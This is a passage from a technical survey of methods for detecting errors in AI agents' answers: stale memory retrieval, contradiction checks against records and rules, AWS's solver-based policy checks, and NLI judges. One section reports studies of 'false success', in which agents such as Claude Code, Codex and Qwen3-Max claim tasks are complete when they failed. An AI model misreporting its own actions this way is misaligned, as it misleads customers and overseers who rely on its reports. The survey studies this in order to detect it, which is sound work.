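Those leftover versions matter if a language model reads the results. Murshed compared two setups that returned the same first result for all 468 questions, but only one also returned outdated versions further down. A small model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 98.3 percent of the questions correctly without the outdated versions and 32.7 percent with them. A stronger model, GLM-4.6, scored 97.9 and 68.4 percent. Showing the year of each statement almost eliminated the difference for both models.

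GLM-4.6 worked less well as the matcher. It was given the four most similar stored statements and had to pick the one, if any, that described the same fact. This returned the current version of the fact 84.6 percent of the time with full names and 45.9 percent with short ones. When it failed, it had usually picked none of the four, even though the right statement was normally among them. However, unlike the linkers, it had no list of names.

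The linkers' results depend on that list, which in the main test contained exactly the subjects that the questions asked about. When Murshed expanded it from 468 names to 2,995, the fuzzy linker went from 11.3 to 28.6 percentage points below perfect write-side matching. Real nicknames were also an obstacle, because comparing letters cannot connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. An entity linker that had the nicknames and ran on both statements and questions reached 0.985.

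StaleBench measures retrieval, so we can only infer what its results mean for error detection. The 53.0 percent figure is not a false-alarm rate. Every fact in the test had changed, whereas a shop's policy file may hold only the current version of each rule (which may itself be out of date). But a detector that does retrieve an old version will flag a correct answer and approve an outdated one. The agent's answer can also mislead the detector's search, a risk the benchmark avoids by leaving the answer out of its questions. If the agent claims that Sagan still rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and the detector searches with that sentence, the closest match will probably be the old record that supports it. Searching with the customer's question, or with the claimed value removed, should reduce the problem.

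### True records from the wrong context

A record can be true, current and on topic but still belong to someone else. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a record admissible if it may be used for the question at hand, and they test three conditions. The record must belong to the right person or project (its scope), the policy in force must permit its use, and its status must suit the question. For example, a cancelled departure date is inadmissible for an out-of-office message, but a question about how a patient's medication times have changed requires both the old and new times.

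Each condition can be met, violated or unresolved. The record is admissible if all three are met and inadmissible if any is violated. Otherwise it is unresolved, and a detector should return no verdict.

A test of the scope condition used 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks of long-term memory. It compared searching everyone's records with searching only the records of the person concerned, using trusted account labels to identify them.

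| Measure | All records | Right person's records only |
|---|---|---|
| Required records found in the top 20 | 43.2% | 53.3% |
| Questions with at least 80% of the required records found | 23.7% | 31.1% |
| Share of results from the wrong person, where the search found enough | 8.4% | 0% |
| Records compared per question | 90,122 | 1,551 |

The direction of this result was certain in advance, because every required record carried the right label and removing other people's records could only move it up the list. The experiment measured how large the benefit was. Even the restricted search found enough records for fewer than a third of the questions, so most of the retrieval problem remains unsolved. The benefit also depends on the labels, and it was no longer consistent when the researchers deleted or swapped a fifth of them.

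Language models were poor at judging admissibility from the text alone. On 72 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23 percent of the inadmissible records and wrongly rejected 6 percent of the required ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 5 percent and wrongly rejected 2 percent. Neither model could catch violations at any setting that rejected at most 1 percent of the required records. This is unsurprising for scope, because a note about smoked trout at the market may not show whose it is. A shop should therefore use the customer's account and order number to limit the search before it compares any text.

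The evidence is weaker for the other two conditions. Two human reviewers agreed almost perfectly about scope and moderately about whether a record was current, but barely more than expected by chance about whether a policy prohibited its use.

### Strict and loose matching

A strict matcher applies a trusted fact to an answer only when the thing, property and conditions all clearly fit. This prevents false alarms but leaves more answers unchecked. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) used word patterns to narrow a search of state unemployment laws, and the most specific patterns could miss provisions that legislators had worded differently. Loose matching can link statements to facts that don't apply to them. When Murshed let any part of a name count as a match, "John" and "Democratic" helped link 42 percent of 6,083 unrelated statements to one of the facts in the test. Requiring whole-word matches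 between names cut that share to 2.5 percent.

Loosening a matcher, which pairs answers with trusted facts, can add more false alarms than catches because most answers are correct. In an invented example, 50 of an agent's 1,000 answers are wrong. A strict matcher finds a trusted fact for 60 percent of the answers, and 99 percent of its matches are right. A loose one finds a fact for 80 percent, and 90 percent of its matches are right. The example also assumes that the comparison between answer and fact is perfect and that a wrongly matched fact contradicts the answer half the time. The strict matcher then catches about 30 wrong answers and raises 3 false alarms, while the loose one catches 38 and raises 38 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, falls from 91 to 50 percent.

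An operator can get some of the benefit of both by using a loose search followed by a strict check. The search retrieves every rule that might apply, including those that mention "audio equipment" when the customer wrote "cans" (headphones). The detector then checks each rule's conditions against the order record and discards the rules that fail. If none remain, it returns no verdict and logs the near misses, which the operator can use to decide which synonyms or rules to add.

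### When several anchors still fit

Choosing the newest version settles only some conflicts between stored facts correctly. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of conflict in *MemConflict*. If a person has moved house, the newer address is right. If someone later misstates the person's birthplace, the older record is right. Both records may also be right under different conditions, as when a person prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The two returns rules are of this third kind. If the shop wrote the opened-electronics rule first and the general rule a year later, picking the newer one would give the wrong anchor.

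Even when a fact really has changed, the detector needs the version that applies to the case. If the shop shortens its returns period in March for new orders only, a February order keeps the old terms. Each version therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the search has to use them. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system for agents, on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated statements as invalid, but its default search did not use these marks and put the current version first 34.7 percent of the time. Giving priority to valid statements raised this to 83.3 percent.

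If the detector can't identify which anchor applies, it can compare the claim with every candidate. If the right anchor is among the candidates, a claim that contradicts all of them must be wrong, and a claim that agrees with all of them agrees with the right one. If the results differ between candidates, the detector should return no verdict.

Suppose the customer never said whether she had opened the box. If the agent claims that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, the detector can raise an alarm without this information, because the claim contradicts both the 30-day rule for sealed boxes and the 14-day rule for opened ones. It can also raise an alarm if the agent claims that she can still return her headphones on day 40. On day 20, that claim is true if the box is sealed and false if it is open, so the detector must get the missing information or return no verdict.

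## Exact comparison with records and rules

Once a detector has found the right anchor, it must check whether the answer contradicts it. This is easiest when the anchor is a database field or a precise rule, because the detector can compare values or apply logic instead of using a language model to compare two texts.

### When two values contradict each other

Two different values contradict each other only if they describe the same attribute of the same entity, at the same time and under the same conditions, and the attribute can have only one value. If a customer's record gives her home city as Paris and the agent writes that she works in Lyon, both can be true, because a home and a workplace are different attributes. If the record contains one phone number and the agent mentions another, both may be hers, since a person can have several.

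Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, give a formal version of this test for the memory of a personal assistant. Two stored facts ρ₁ and ρ₂ conflict if

V(ρ₁) ∩ V(ρ₂) ≠ ∅ and f(ρ₁) ⊥ f(ρ₂).

Here V is the period in which a fact holds, f gives the value of some attribute, and ⊥ means that two values exclude each other. The test covers only attributes for which someone has declared such a constraint, for example that a person has at most one active employer.

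Two periods overlap if each starts before the other ends. A period includes its first moment but not its last, so a sale price that ends at midnight doesn't conflict with the regular price that starts at midnight. The times in records are often too coarse for this test. If the carrier's log places a parcel in Leeds on 3 May and the agent reports that it was in York on 3 May, the parcel may have passed through both cities that day. Cheng and colleagues call such a pair a potential conflict and leave the user to judge it, but an error detector should return no verdict.

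Leaving out the single-value condition leads to false alarms. In *TOKI*, Wang (2026) counts two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and attribute, different values and overlapping periods. In Wang's example, a patient's record lists penicillin and a later entry lists amoxicillin. The new drug may have replaced the old one, or the patient may be taking both, but the definition treats either case as a contradiction. Read literally, it would also treat "lives in Paris" and "lives in France" as contradictory. The system tested in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) runs its contradiction detector only on attributes it treats as single-valued.

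Someone therefore has to decide whether each attribute can have several values. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, which Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), provides for customers of its checking software, recommends one field with fixed options for the type of leave an employee requests, because a request can be for parental or medical leave but not both. It recommends separate true-or-false fields for "veteran" and "teacher". If a policy had a single "customer type" field instead, the software would report a true statement about a veteran who teaches as a contradiction.

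Whether a claim conflicts with a stored fact also depends on its wording. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory systems, instructs its judging model never to treat plans, questions, advice or hypothetical statements as conflicting with a current fact. An agent that writes "we plan to accept returns for 60 days next year" has not contradicted a 30-day policy that applies today.

### Units, rounding, ranges and lists

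Before comparing two numbers, the detector has to convert them to the same unit and check that they measure the same thing. A 24-month warranty is the same as a two-year warranty. A refund that takes five business days usually takes seven calendar days, and a price of $100 before 20 percent tax is $120 with tax. But 30 days from purchase and 30 days from delivery are different deadlines, even though the numbers match.

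Testing for equality is too strict when a number is rounded or given as a range. A better test compares the sets of values that the anchor and the claim allow. For an attribute with one true value, let A be the set allowed by the anchor and C the set allowed by the claim. If A and C share no values, the claim contradicts the anchor. If every value in A is also in C, the claim follows from the anchor. Otherwise, the anchor doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

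| Anchor | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel weighs 2.46 kg | It weighs about 2.5 kg (2.45 to 2.55) | Agrees |
| Delivery takes 3 to 5 days | Delivery takes no more than a week | Agrees |
| Delivery takes 3 to 5 days | Delivery takes 4 days | No verdict |
| Delivery takes 3 to 5 days | Delivery takes at least 10 days | Contradicts |

How much rounding to allow depends on how the agent phrased the number. "About $49" fairly describes a price of $48.60, but "$49.00" is wrong. A fixed tolerance of one percent would be a poor substitute because it would let the agent misquote the price of a $2,000 laptop by $20.

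The sets have to contain possible values of the attribute itself. A 30-day returns policy contradicts a 60-day one, even though both allow a return on day 20, because the attribute is the deadline, which cannot be both 30 and 60 days.

The detector also needs to know whether a list is complete. Suppose the shop's file lists Visa and Mastercard, and the agent tells a customer that the shop accepts American Express. The agent has contradicted the file only if the file lists every card the shop accepts. Similarly, a second phone number for the customer would contradict her record if the record stated that she had only one.

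### Contradicting a set of rules

Some contradictions appear only when the detector combines several facts. The shop's 14-day rule for opened electronics doesn't mention the customer with the headphones, and her order record doesn't mention whether she can return them. Together they imply that she can't. Let M be the rules, P the facts of the case and C the agent's claim. The claim contradicts the rules if M, P and C cannot all be true. In logical notation this is

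M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C,

meaning that the opposite of C follows from M and P together.

Before testing an answer, the detector must check that M and P are compatible. If the rules and the facts already contradict each other, M, P and C cannot all be true whatever the agent claimed, and the test would reject every answer, including correct ones.

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that carries out this test. AWS released it to all customers in August 2025 as part of Bedrock Guardrails, its safety filters for AI applications. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models translate it into variables and if-then rules in a formal language. When an agent answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into statements about the same variables. Background facts become premises (P) and the agent's assertions become claims (C). Finally,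 the service runs an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical and numerical statements all true, or proves that none exist.

The example in AWS's documentation is a rule about parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The symbol `=>` means "if … then", so a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible. Suppose an employee writes that he works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether he can take parental leave. The agent tells him he can. The language models translate his question into `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the agent's answer into `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. Since 18 is more than 12, the answer follows from the rule and the result is VALID.

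Changing the conversation slightly produces the other results.

| Result | When it occurs | Example | Outcome for an error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and facts | Full-time, 18 months; agent says yes | Agrees |
| INVALID | The opposite of the claim follows | Full-time, 18 months; agent says no | Contradicts |
| SATISFIABLE | Neither follows | Full-time, 6 months; agent says yes | No verdict |
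| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Employee says he is both full-time and part-time | No verdict |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about the meaning | Employee says "2 years"; one model records 24 months and another records nothing | No verdict |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variable for some of the text | Agent says the leave is fully paid | No verdict |

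There is also a result called TOO_COMPLEX, for input that exceeds the service's processing capacity.

In the SATISFIABLE example, the agent told an employee with six months of service that he was eligible. The check missed this error because the rule only states that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible. It doesn't exclude anyone else, so the solver can find a consistent scenario in which the agent is right. To catch the error, the policy needs a second rule that anyone eligible must be full-time and have more than 12 months of service. People who write policies often intend "if" to mean "only if", and a literal translation loses that meaning.

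An IMPOSSIBLE result can reveal a fault in the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, who built the service at AWS, describes a test on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy starts with a general statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions further down. The automatic translation turned the general statement into an absolute rule. When a passenger who had been denied boarding asked about a refund and was told yes, one rule implied a refund and another ruled it out. The answer was correct, but without the safeguard, a detector could have used the faulty rule to "prove" it wrong.

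An operator also has to check the result for each claim. AWS's service gives the whole answer the most severe result among its claims, and it ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and IMPOSSIBLE as more severe than INVALID. If one claim is contradicted and another is unclear, the overall result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, and a detector that reads only the overall result will miss the contradiction.

### Where a solver helps

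A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues use the example of a park that charges seniors as follows:

- Admission costs $37.50 in the low season.
- Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the admission fee with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1. They must buy them in batches of five, and using any credits reduces the senior discount to 25 percent.
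- A 10 percent tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no.

The chatbot's answer is right unless the visitor buys credits, so the result is SATISFIABLE. With the full discount, the fee is $22.50 plus $10, or $35.75 after tax. The solver found a cheaper way, using the lower discount. The fee is then $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. She spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is six cents less than she has. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid.

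Some written rules are too vague to check exactly. *interwhen* (2026), which converts policies into code that checks an agent's work, contrasts a rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go to the original payment source with an instruction to "respond as soon as possible". A program can check the refund rule by comparing two account numbers, but it can't check the instruction unless someone replaces it with a time limit. Some exact checks don't need a solver. For example, AWS advises customers to use ordinary code to test whether a password meets a set of requirements.

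### What Amazon's 99 percent figure measures

Amazon advertises Automated Reasoning checks with the figure "up to 99%". AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes this as verification accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it more specifically as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". Neither announcement explains how AWS arrived at the figure.

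The closest published measurement is in the paper by An and colleagues, who report more than 99 percent "soundness". They define this as

soundness = 1 − (number of wrong answers approved ÷ number of all decisions),

where "approved" means that the result was VALID. They tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. The other 186 included answers with a missing condition, answers with the conclusion reversed and questions that the document couldn't answer. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions in total. The service approved 179 answers and was wrong about 10 of them.

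| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions that were not wrong approvals (soundness) | 99.4% |
| Approvals that were right | 94.4% |
| Correct answers that the service approved | 14.9% |
| Decisions that were right | 42.4% |

A check can score high on soundness by approving very little, as the researchers acknowledge. A check that approved nothing would score 100 percent, and one that approved 179 of these answers at random would score about 96.5 percent. The service scored higher than random approval and higher than a panel of three language-model judges, which returned VALID only when all three approved. The panel approved 30 wrong answers, compared with the service's 10, but it also approved 32.4 percent of the correct answers, more than twice as many as the service.

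An and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade for banks and hospitals, where approving a wrong answer does much more damage than sending a correct one back for revision or to a member of staff. That is a reasonable argument for a system that releases only approved answers. An error detector depends instead on the INVALID results, which the paper doesn't evaluate separately but groups with SATISFIABLE, TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and the rest as "not valid". We therefore don't know how many wrong answers the service would have caught as contradictions, or how many correct answers it would have called INVALID. But an operator shouldn't treat every unapproved answer as an error, because in this test that would have flagged 85 percent of the correct answers.

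This test used automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected. After the researchers spent several hours correcting the Ryanair policy by hand, the share of correct answers that were approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But this comparison had only 62 test cases, some of which they had used while making the corrections. They also note that they created the wrong answers in the larger test by mechanically altering correct ones, so real agents may make different mistakes.

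### Translation errors

According to AWS's documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but its result is reliable only if the language models correctly translated the text into the statements the solver starts from. The models can mistranslate the policy, which will affect every answer checked against it, or a particular question and answer.

Even when the solver works correctly, mistakes in translating the policy can cause false alarms or missed errors. Suppose a model translates "opened electronics: 14 days" as a 14-day limit on all electronics. This rule is too strict, so the detector will raise an alarm when the agent correctly tells a customer with a sealed box that she has 30 days. If the model instead applies the limit only to opened headphones, the rule is too weak, and the detector will miss the error when the agent tells a customer with an opened speaker that she has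 30 days.

The service tries to catch translation errors by comparing translations from several models. It also uses the solver for this comparison, since two translations can mean the same thing but be written differently. In tests by An and colleagues, the service accepted a translation only if all three models agreed. This reduced wrong approvals from 27 with a single translation to 10, but it also reduced the share of correct answers approved from 28.0 to 14.9 percent.

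Models can also agree on a wrong translation. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested this on security requirements for AWS's cloud services. One example is "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, a certificate from both computers, or a certificate plus a signed token that authorizes payments. The first reading is too weak for a service that must meet the card industry's security standard, which requires proof that the payment itself is authorized. The researchers generated many translations of each requirement, grouped the equivalent ones and chose the largest group. In 5 of the 20 cases that experts reviewed, the chosen translation would have permitted something the requirement forbids.

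They instead arrange the translations from strictest to most permissive and ask a language model about the difference between neighbours, for example whether requests with a certificate but no token still meet the requirement. This method was safe in all 20 cases. For another 152 requirements, the researchers inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged as suspicious and found three unsafe ones. There may be more among the choices they didn't inspect.

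Another way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, translate the logic back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, at least one of the translations changed the meaning. The method doesn't need a correct translation to compare against, and they applied it to Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife. But two versions that agree can both be wrong. If the first translation of a 14-day limit on opened electronics drops the word "opened", the English version will describe a limit on all electronics, and the second translation can repeat the mistake.

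Better descriptions of the variables prevent some errors. AWS compares two descriptions of the variable `tenureMonths`. With only "how long the employee has worked", a model may mishandle "2 years". The better description specifies complete months of continuous employment and includes an instruction to convert years to months. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools, added in June 2026, that rewrite such descriptions and adjust the rules until a policy passes the customer's tests. The customer still has to write tests with the correct expected results.

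Some ambiguities are in the policy itself, so no translation can resolve them. For example, Ryanair's policy says passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight, and only the airline can decide that.

### When an agent reports something it did not do

Agents also make claims about their own actions. If the shop's agent writes "I have refunded $40 to your card," the natural place to check is the payment system, which either contains the refund or doesn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the system shows otherwise. A customer who is falsely told of a refund has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

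Advani examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents used eight models from late 2025 and early 2026. After each run, the benchmark compares the final state of the database with the state a correct run should produce. The two states differed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as a claim of success and phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "transferring you to a human" as an honest failure.

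| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. False success occurred in about 6 percent of all runs. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to produce written arguments that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

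The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer could inspect the phone and notice that it still didn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain of its kind and had just 15 cases of false success.

Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not need to interpret their wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. This figure excludes agents that always reported success and runs that stopped without a report. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

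Newer agents still do this, at least when they control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ended 82.1 percent of its failed attempts by claiming that the task was complete, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex did so in 70.9 percent of its own. The agents had often received enough evidence to detect the failure. A separate model that saw only the final camera images the agent had already received recognized 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports lower rates for three agents on other robot tasks, between 15.0 and 34.2 percent of failed attempts.

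### Why a transcript is not enough

Language models did poorly at spotting false success from transcripts when Advani tested five of them as judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, with several different prompts. Each judge was measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Even judges given the full task specification, which included the actions the agent should have taken, scored no higher.

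The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated runs with phrases like "successfully" as more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. On AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions, the best score was 0.54. There they had to distinguish false successes from honest failures, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stronger judges might do better now, but they would still be inferring the outcome from a transcript.

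Simple statistical classifiers did much better. On tasks not used in training, a classifier that counted words and phrases in tau2-bench transcripts reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and one that counted sequences of actions in AppWorld reached about 0.95. When the tau2-bench classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged were false successes.

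But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, which Advani could produce because the benchmarks supply the correct final state. An operator of a live agent would need another source of labels. The classifiers also don't transfer well between domains. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, they had an AUROC of about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the system's state directly where more is at stake.

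### Checking the state of the system

A direct check looks up the record that the action should have created or changed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) expresses this as a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the system after the action. For an invoice, the postcondition is that the database contains a row with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that a row exists would not catch an invoice for the wrong amount. To check the claim "I have refunded $40 to your card," the shop's detector would look for a $40 refund on the customer's order, made during the conversation to the card she paid with.

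The check should read the payment system's records rather than the agent's log, which may repeat the agent's mistake. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* states that a signal produced by a mechanism can't reveal that the mechanism has failed. For example, a tool that returns "success" before the payment provider rejects the refund will mislead both the agent and any detector that trusts the tool's reply.

A new refund may take a few minutes to appear in the records, and a detector that checks too early will raise a false alarm. The detector should return no verdict at first and check again once the normal delay has passed.

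The same lookup can catch the opposite error, when an agent says that an action failed but it worked. *CodeActionBench* calls this an underclaim. If the agent wrongly tells the customer that it couldn't issue her refund, she may ask again and receive the money twice. A detector that compares claims with records can't check a run in which the agent makes no claim. *CodeActionBench* found that Claude Sonnet 5 ended 70 of 75 attempts without stating whether it had succeeded, nearly always because it had run out of its allowed budget.

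### The intended state is missing

A benchmark can compare an agent's result with a known correct one, which a live detector doesn't have. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), for example, the evaluator replays the correct actions to produce a "gold state" and compares the final database with it. In live use, a shop's payment system contains only what the agent did. The correct action isn't recorded anywhere, because it depends on what the customer wanted and what the policy allowed.

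Comparing the agent's claim with the records partly makes up for this. If the agent says it issued a refund and the payment system has none, the detector can flag the contradiction without determining whether the customer deserved a refund. But suppose a customer has two recent orders, one for headphones and one for a kettle that cost the same, and asks for a refund on the headphones. The agent refunds the kettle and writes, "I have refunded your order." The comparison finds no contradiction, because the payment system shows a refund for the right amount to the right card, and the claim is true of the kettle order.

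Advani's false-success figures can include cases like this. A run counted as a false success if the final database was wrong and the closing message claimed success. This could happen when the agent did exactly what it described but to the wrong order, or when it left out another part of the task. The figures therefore don't show how many of these failures a live check against the database would catch.

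A detector can use rules to catch some actions on the wrong order. If the shop refunds only goods that have arrived back at its warehouse, and the customer still has the kettle, the refund breaks the rule and the detector can raise an alarm. If she has sent both items back, the refund breaks no rule. The detector would then have to compare the order number in the payment system with the customer's message, which may not make clear which order she meant if she wrote only "the thing I sent back last week".

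## Judging contradiction between passages of text

Many anchors exist only as text, such as a paragraph in a returns policy or a product description, and not as database fields or formal rules. The detector then has to judge whether two pieces of text conflict, a task researchers call natural language inference (NLI). A checker receives a premise (here the anchor) and a hypothesis (the agent's claim) and labels the pair as entailment (the claim follows from the anchor), contradiction or neutral. These labels correspond to the detector's three outcomes.

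Suppose the anchor is "Customers may return opened electronics within 14 days of delivery."

| Claim | NLI label | Detector's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| You can send opened headphones back up to two weeks after they arrive | Entailment | Agrees |
| You have a month to return opened headphones | Contradiction | Contradicts |
| We refund opened headphones within five days | Neutral | No verdict |

### Three kinds of checker

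The checkers that need the least computing power to run locally are small classifiers, which developers train on pairs of texts labelled by people or larger models. DeBERTa-MNLI is a common example. A classifier can only choose among the labels in its training data, so an operator can't later make it judge something else by rewording the question.

Decision models are newer, and several companies released them in 2026. The caller supplies the claim, the evidence, a question and a fixed list of possible answers. The model returns one answer from the list and a probability for every answer on it, and writes no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra.

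The probabilities need checking before anyone uses them to set a threshold. Among claims that Jev gave about a 5 percent chance of being supported by the document, human annotators had marked 29 percent as supported. If the only possible answers are "supported" and "not supported", a low probability of support may mean that the document contradicts the claim or that it doesn't mention the subject. An operator can distinguish these two cases by offering a separate answer for each.

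The third kind of checker is a general language model with a prompt that describes the task. It is usually the most expensive, but an operator can change what it checks for by editing a sentence in the prompt. This is also a risk, because a small change in wording can change most of the verdicts.

### Unsupported claims and contradicted claims

Let R be the anchor and c the claim. "R does not support c" (R ⊭ c) is a weaker statement than "R contradicts c" (R ⊨ ¬c). Suppose a shop's agent correctly adds that customers can drop parcels at the train station, and the returns policy doesn't mention the station. The policy doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't contradict it either. A checker that treats unsupported claims as contradictions will flag every correct addition of this kind.

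In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer 300 questions from public collections that come with short reference answers. A person then labelled the 900 answers, looking up facts where necessary, and found 499 correct and 401 wrong. An NLI classifier, set to flag every answer that the reference didn't entail, wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers.

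The researchers also gave language models two prompts. In one, they asked whether the reference supported the answer. In the other, they told the model to flag only contradictions and false specific details, and not to penalise information merely because it was missing from the reference.

| Judge | Correct answers flagged, support prompt | Correct answers flagged, error prompt | Wrong answers missed, support prompt | Wrong answers missed, error prompt |
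|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

The error prompt cut GPT-5.4's false alarms by four fifths, but the model also missed 43 more wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was already fairly tolerant of additions under the support prompt, so a judge's capability doesn't determine how it treats missing information. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, missed most of the wrong answers with the error prompt. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, adding structure to the support prompt didn't help and shortening the error prompt did no harm, which suggests that the improvement came from the criterion and not from the longer instructions.

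The error prompt is still too broad for an anchor check. It lets the judge flag a detail that the reference doesn't mention if the judge believes the detail is false. Such a flag relies on the judge's own knowledge, which may contain the same mistakes as the agent's.

A narrower prompt comes from Verint, a customer-service software company. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team compared possible replacements for the model behind a question-answering service. A standard metric from the RAGAS toolkit tended to mark answers wrong for including correct information that the reference lacked. The team instead gave a language model the question, the answer and a numbered list of reference statements, and asked, "Which (if any) of the ground-truths contradict the answer?" The model replies with the numbers of those statements or with nothing,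 so each reported contradiction can be traced to a specific reference statement. It has no way to report that a claim in the answer is merely unsupported.

Casey and colleagues compared both methods with human grading on two sets of questions. The RAGAS metric rejected 23 of 98 correct answers and caught 11 of 22 wrong ones. The contradiction-only prompt rejected 13 of the 98 and caught 14 of 24. A third prompt, which supplies the full source text and also checks whether the answer is complete, did better, rejecting 9 of 98 and catching 17 of 22. The company used it for its final comparison. These samples are small, but the comparison shows a limit of contradiction checks, which can miss incomplete answers. For example, an agent that tells a customer to post her headphones within 14 days but leaves out the form she must enclose has not contradicted the source.

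Other researchers' prompts also distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses missing evidence with contrary evidence and inflates the rate of false claims. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives decision models a similar rule, under which an unsupported or uncertain claim doesn't count as a factual contradiction.

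*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the opposite convention, counting a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. This makes sense when the collection would almost certainly contain the evidence if the claim were true. A shop could apply this convention to a complete list of accepted payment cards, but not to a returns policy that covers only the common cases.

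### The main benchmark for these checkers

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark that combines 11 collections of claims, each paired with a document and a human label. Its test set has 29,320 claims. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which for each collection is

½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected),

and then averages the 11 results. About 78 percent of the test claims are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 78 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

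In mid-November 2026, the best averages were close to 79.5 percent. Hobbs and Hinson scored 79.51 with GauntletScore, their own company's product, and the decision model nimble-v4-max scored 79.45, a difference well within the margin of error. Small classifiers score nearly as high. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a classifier that scored 78.1 with one billion parameters, compared with 27 billion for nimble-v4-max. It writes a short explanation before each verdict, and a version trained without that step scored 57.5.

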